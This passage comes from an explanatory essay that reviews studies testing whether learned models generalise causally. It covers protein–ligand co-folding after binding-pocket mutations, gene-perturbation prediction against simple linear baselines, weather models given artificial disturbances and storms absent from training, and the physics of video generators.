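| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | Two models left it in the pocket, two shifted it but kept it close | 0% |
| Amino acids unlike the originals in size and polarity | In the pocket, in much the same position | 0% |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulated ATP still bound two-thirds as often as before. The other two results are much stronger evidence. In some of the predicted structures, atoms of the ATP overlapped atoms of the protein. Three of the four models made the same kind of error on MEK1, which, unlike CDK2, was not in their training data.

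Masters and colleagues repeated the replacements on 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. For the original proteins, 78 per cent of its more confident predictions were correct. After the replacements, it still put the ligand in the original position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases. The contents of the pocket therefore affect its predictions some of the time. It is unclear how often the predictions should have changed, because the published simulations cover only CDK2 and one other protein.

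The other protein binds glucose. The researchers added methyl groups to the glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose was bound 91 per cent of the time with no methyl groups, 81 per cent with one and 6 per cent with two. Chai-1 therefore moved the glucose too early, while Boltz-1 kept it near the pocket even when every site had a methyl group.

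The models' inputs explain much of this. Most co-folding models first look up related proteins and the known structures of similar proteins. Changing 11 amino acids barely affects which relatives the search finds, so much of the input still describes the original protein. Relatives are good predictors of where a ligand binds in nature, just as the hospital was a good predictor of pneumonia, but they don't help predict binding after someone has deliberately ruined the pocket.

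The models in this test also have no good way to indicate that a ligand would not bind. They must put the ligand somewhere, and their training structures include only complexes that formed. A low confidence score could have served as a warning, but the share of ligands that stayed in place hardly depended on AlphaFold 3's confidence.

Co-folding models can succeed with new ligands. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three of them on a coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and the newer Boltz-2 each placed more than half of the ligands correctly. But the models failed to predict common changes in the protein's shape, including the opening of a large loop. The test left the binding pocket intact, so it does not show whether ruining the pocket would change Boltz-2's predictions.

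Testing on newer structures also doesn't guarantee unfamiliar problems, because a new structure can closely resemble an old one. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data, however one defines success. The chemist Pat Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, says accuracy falls almost linearly as that similarity decreases.

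### Cells: the effect of switching genes on or off

A cell's genes influence one another's activity. Biologists study this by turning a gene's activity up or down and measuring how active thousands of other genes become. The experiments are expensive, and nobody can test every pair of genes, so a model that predicted the results would be useful. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported in 2023 that its model predicted these results better than the alternatives, even for genes whose activity nobody had changed in the training data. Later models, such as scGPT and scFoundation, first train on measurements of millions of ordinary cells.

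Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some very simple rules. One experiment had switched up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor just adds the two separate effects:

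prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for neither

(The results are on a logarithmic scale.) All seven models had larger errors than this sum, which uses no data on pairs at all.

The sum cannot predict interactions, where two genes together have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects suggest. None of the deep models predicted interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change. That rule often counts as predicting that the genes partly cancel each other's effects. For example, if gene A raises a measurement by 2 units and gene B raises it by 1, the sum is 3, and a prediction of no change is far below that. Such cancellation was about four times as common in the data as mutual strengthening, so the rule was often right.

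For most of the measured genes, three models made the same predictions whichever genes the experimenters had switched, which may explain why the models did so badly. Such a model can be accurate about the typical cell but has almost no usable information about what a particular intervention does.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that the training data had never included as targets. No deep model consistently beat the average result of all the training experiments, or a linear model of the form

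prediction = G W Pᵀ + b

where b is that average, G describes each measured gene by a short list of numbers, P does the same for each switched gene, and W is a table of weights fitted to the data. The researchers could then keep the linear model and change only where G or P came from. Taking G from models that had trained on ordinary cells helped little. Taking P from switching experiments in a different type of cell beat every other method consistently.

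This is good evidence that interventional data is valuable, but not that the model learned the mechanism. The other experiments had often perturbed the same genes, and the predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in both cell types, so the linear model may mostly have applied known effects from one cell type to the other.

### Disputes over the scoring of gene predictions

This study's main measure was squared error, which can hide a partial success. Suppose an experiment lowers one gene's activity by 2 units and doesn't change the others. A model that picks out the right gene but predicts a fall of 5 is off by 3, while a prediction of no change is off by only 2. The model is still more useful to a biologist looking for the affected gene.

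Other measures can make a simple rule look better than it is. If most interventions stress cells, and stressed cells respond similarly, the average of past experiments will correlate well with a new result without containing anything specific to the new gene. *Systema*, an evaluation method designed to measure effects beyond these shared changes, showed that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

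Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they tried a correlation measure and several selections of genes. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer benchmarks with measures on which the large pretrained models do better, and describes the matter as unsettled. It recommends choosing the measure according to how people will use the predictions. The original claim, that these models had learned enough about genes to predict new experiments in general, still lacks good support.

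### Weather: artificial disturbances

Learned weather models have a much better record. They train on decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and learn to use the atmosphere's present state to predict its state some hours later. They now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on most standard measures.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, would respond correctly to situations unlike any in its training data. They started with the average atmosphere for a season and held it still by subtracting the change that the network would have made to it:

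next state = N(state) − [N(average) − average] + added heat

Without a disturbance, the network predicts no change, so any change after a disturbance is a response to it. Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards from its source. They had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because training had not required effects to spread at a realistic speed.

In one experiment, the researchers lowered the pressure over part of the North Pacific but left the wind unchanged. This combination hardly ever occurs outside the tropics, where wind and pressure adjust to each other. Air should first rush towards the low pressure, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it flows around the low. After one hour, the network predicted air moving inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the speed was about 10 metres per second and the wind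 had begun to turn to the right, and by six hours it was blowing almost entirely around the low. When they put the disturbance on the equator, where the rotation has little effect on the wind, the air turned more slowly, as it should.

The network also produced realistic waves in response to steady tropical heating, and realistic winter storms over the Pacific. Weak areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic faded, while those more than about 5 hectopascals deep grew into hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a disturbance that had grown rapidly with the vapour present died out. This is the correct response, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour.

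A network could have learned that hurricanes don't occur in dry air without learning why. The adjustment of the wind is harder to explain as the network remembering similar cases. However, Hakim and Masanam compared these results only with textbook expectations and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the network could have the right kind of response but get its size wrong.

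Newer models have passed similar tests. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) placed patches of swell in an otherwise calm ocean, including some physically unrealistic cases, and reports that the waves behaved realistically. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) repeatedly replaced the temperatures in several models with values close to the true ones. This improved the predicted east–west wind high in the atmosphere by 43 per cent in Aurora and 31 per cent in FourCastNet V2. The second test is easier to pass, because true temperatures and winds occur together in the training data, so a learned correlation could produce the same improvement.

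### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead of the atmosphere. They trained 25 copies of an earlier model, FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets. They then tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category, which corresponds to a central pressure below about 970 hectopascals in the reanalysis.

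| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All weather from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All periods with storms of Category 3 or above removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 |
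| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 |

The copies trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather and weaker storms just as well. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken, and a forecaster would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

The training data for these copies included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, which draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from condensing vapour, but this did not help. Training on strong tropical storms in another ocean did help, which suggests that the network learned something about how such storms develop that was not specific to one ocean.

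Sun and colleagues also checked a balance of forces. In a real tropical storm, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure roughly equals the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is gravitational acceleration and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The reanalysis satisfies this equation, but the networks' forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The copies trained on all the storms were no better than those trained without the strong ones.

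Later models look more consistent. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three of them kept wind and pressure in about the same large-scale balance as the reanalysis, once the researchers had smoothed the reanalysis to the models' level of detail. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models on tropical storms. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 and −0.84 in two models, against −0.88 in the reference data. This is a looser test than the balance of forces, because a rank correlation shows only that stronger winds accompany lower pressures. One of the two models, FGN, predicted storm position better than the leading physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms the researchers could compare. Both models still underestimated the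 strongest winds.

### Do learned models fail on record weather?

In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that three learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse than a physics-based model. Several groups have since argued that the comparison was unfair.

The three models give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average error, so they predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a day has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 43 °C and a 90 per cent chance of reaching 38 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38.5 °C. If researchers later select only the days that reached 43 °C, this forecast will be 4.5 degrees too low on every one, even though it was based on the correct probabilities. A physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 43 °C.

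*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so that ensemble's main fault was that its range was too narrow. Even after the correction, the learned models still scored better on measures that also count false alarms.

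Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the learned ensembles' lead grew as heat records were broken by larger margins, but shrank for wind. The choice of score also matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that physics-based models tend to score better if researchers look only at days when an extreme occurred, while learned models tend to score better if researchers treat false alarms as worse than misses.

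This largely answers the claim that learned models fail whenever the weather breaks a record, but it does not explain Sun and colleagues' results. All their copies of FourCastNet had the same training objective, so a pull towards the average cannot explain why only those trained without strong storms failed so badly. The two kinds of test also differ in how new the conditions are. A record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, so a network that can apply what it learned in one place to another may already have similar examples in its training data. The networks trained without strong storms had no examples of them from any region.

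### Better forecasts from less realistic models

In the real atmosphere, small errors grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in the precision of the initial measurements brings a smaller gain. This is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect", and learned weather models do not show it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that a network trained on reversed data could "forecast" the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. Such backward prediction should be practically impossible, because processes such as friction destroy information and make physics equations break down almost immediately when run backwards.

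Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small and fast motions. The network learns the average effect of these motions without tracking them, so it avoids the errors that tracking them would bring. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward by 24 hours and by one hour. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

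The one-hour version also must run 24 times for each day of the forecast, so its errors can build up more. An experiment with a simple mathematical system, Lorenz 96, separates the two explanations better. Networks that were given only the system's large, slow variables mostly lacked the butterfly effect, even with the shortest time step. Networks that were also given the small, fast variables reproduced a similar effect, and with the most complete data their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse.

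Anyone who chose between these networks by accuracy would pick the less realistic one, as with the orbit models that fitted ellipses. That is probably the right choice for forecasting next week's weather, since a coarse model can be correct at its own level, but not for estimating how much a better satellite would improve the forecast.

### Video: realistic pictures and wrong physics

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether learned weather models represent weather only as a sequence of states, like a video that can be played backwards as easily as forwards, without representing what causes it. This doubt is more serious for video generators, which produce clips from a text prompt or opening images. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that these generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

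In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video generators in a simulated two-dimensional world of moving and colliding balls, where they could calculate the correct continuation. The generators were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and larger models and datasets did not solve the problem. In unfamiliar cases, the generators tended to imitate the nearest training example, matching examples by colour more readily than by speed. They did better when the test recombined familiar elements in new ways, and improved further as the training data covered more combinations.

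Real scenes are harder to score because nobody has the equations for everything in them. *Physics-IQ*, a benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), gives a video generator the beginning of a filmed physical event and compares its continuation with what happened. A clip that looks good but shows the wrong events should therefore score badly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) notes that many other benchmarks record only whether a clip breaks a physical rule, not by how much or where.

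Recent open generators still do poorly on PhyWorldBench, a set of 1,050 prompts. To pass, a clip must follow the prompt and meet physical criteria written for that scene. *PhyEvolve* (2026) reports overall scores of 6.2 per cent for LTX-Video, 16.5 per cent for the newer LTX-Video-2.5 and 17.3 per cent for Step-Video-T2V. On prompts that deliberately describe something unphysical, none of the three scored above 2 per cent. A generator that represented gravity as a separate rule might be able to reverse it on request, but the low scores may also arise because these prompts are unlike most captions in the training data. The scores are weak evidence about the leading commercial generators, which may be much better.

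A prompt can also state the outcome that a video model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if somebody asks for a clip of an apple falling from a tree, the apple may fall only because the prompt says so. A fairer prompt would describe the apple and the breaking stalk but leave out the fall.

*NewtPhys* (2026) tests models that interpret video, not models that generate it. It simulates the physics of realistic objects, so the forces on them are known exactly. It asks 56 vision-language models 141,000 questions and uses probes to look for physical quantities in 10 vision networks. The models had clear weaknesses in basic Newtonian physics. Scores on most of the popular common-sense tests predicted a model's performance poorly, so a high score on everyday questions about a scene is weak evidence that a model can work out the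 forces in it.

### Does better training data give better structure?

Comparing the four fields directly is risky because they differ in inputs, tasks and scoring. The best evidence comes from two experiments that changed the training data but kept the model the same. In cells, descriptions of genes learned from gene-switching experiments outperformed those learned from ordinary cells. In weather, training FourCastNet on strong storms in one ocean improved its forecasts of strong storms in another.

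The amount of training data mattered less than its content. Removing a random quarter of the weather data did not noticeably harm FourCastNet as long as the strong storms stayed in. Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how sensitive AlphaFold 3 was to a ruined binding site. The content also has to involve the right mechanism, since low pressures in other kinds of storm did not help.

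Weather models are a difficult case for the view that a network needs interventions to learn causal structure. Nobody experiments on the atmosphere at this scale, yet Pangu-Weather responded sensibly to artificial disturbances. The form of the training data probably explains this. Reanalysis records most of the atmosphere's large-scale state every hour, in a huge variety of situations that all follow the same laws. Lowering the pressure over the Pacific therefore gives the network just another starting state, and few hidden causes remain to distort its forecast. In contrast, measurements of ordinary cells are mostly snapshots in which unrecorded causes affect many genes together. Someone has to act on the cells to separate a cause from the things that vary with it, as with a thermostat that never varies its behaviour.

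A model can predict better after a change without having a better causal structure. The linear model of cells may have reused known effects. The FourCastNet copies trained on all the storms predicted the strongest ones much better, but came no closer to the balance of forces in a real storm. In the Lorenz system, the fuller data gave the networks a more faithful structure, but their forecasts got worse.
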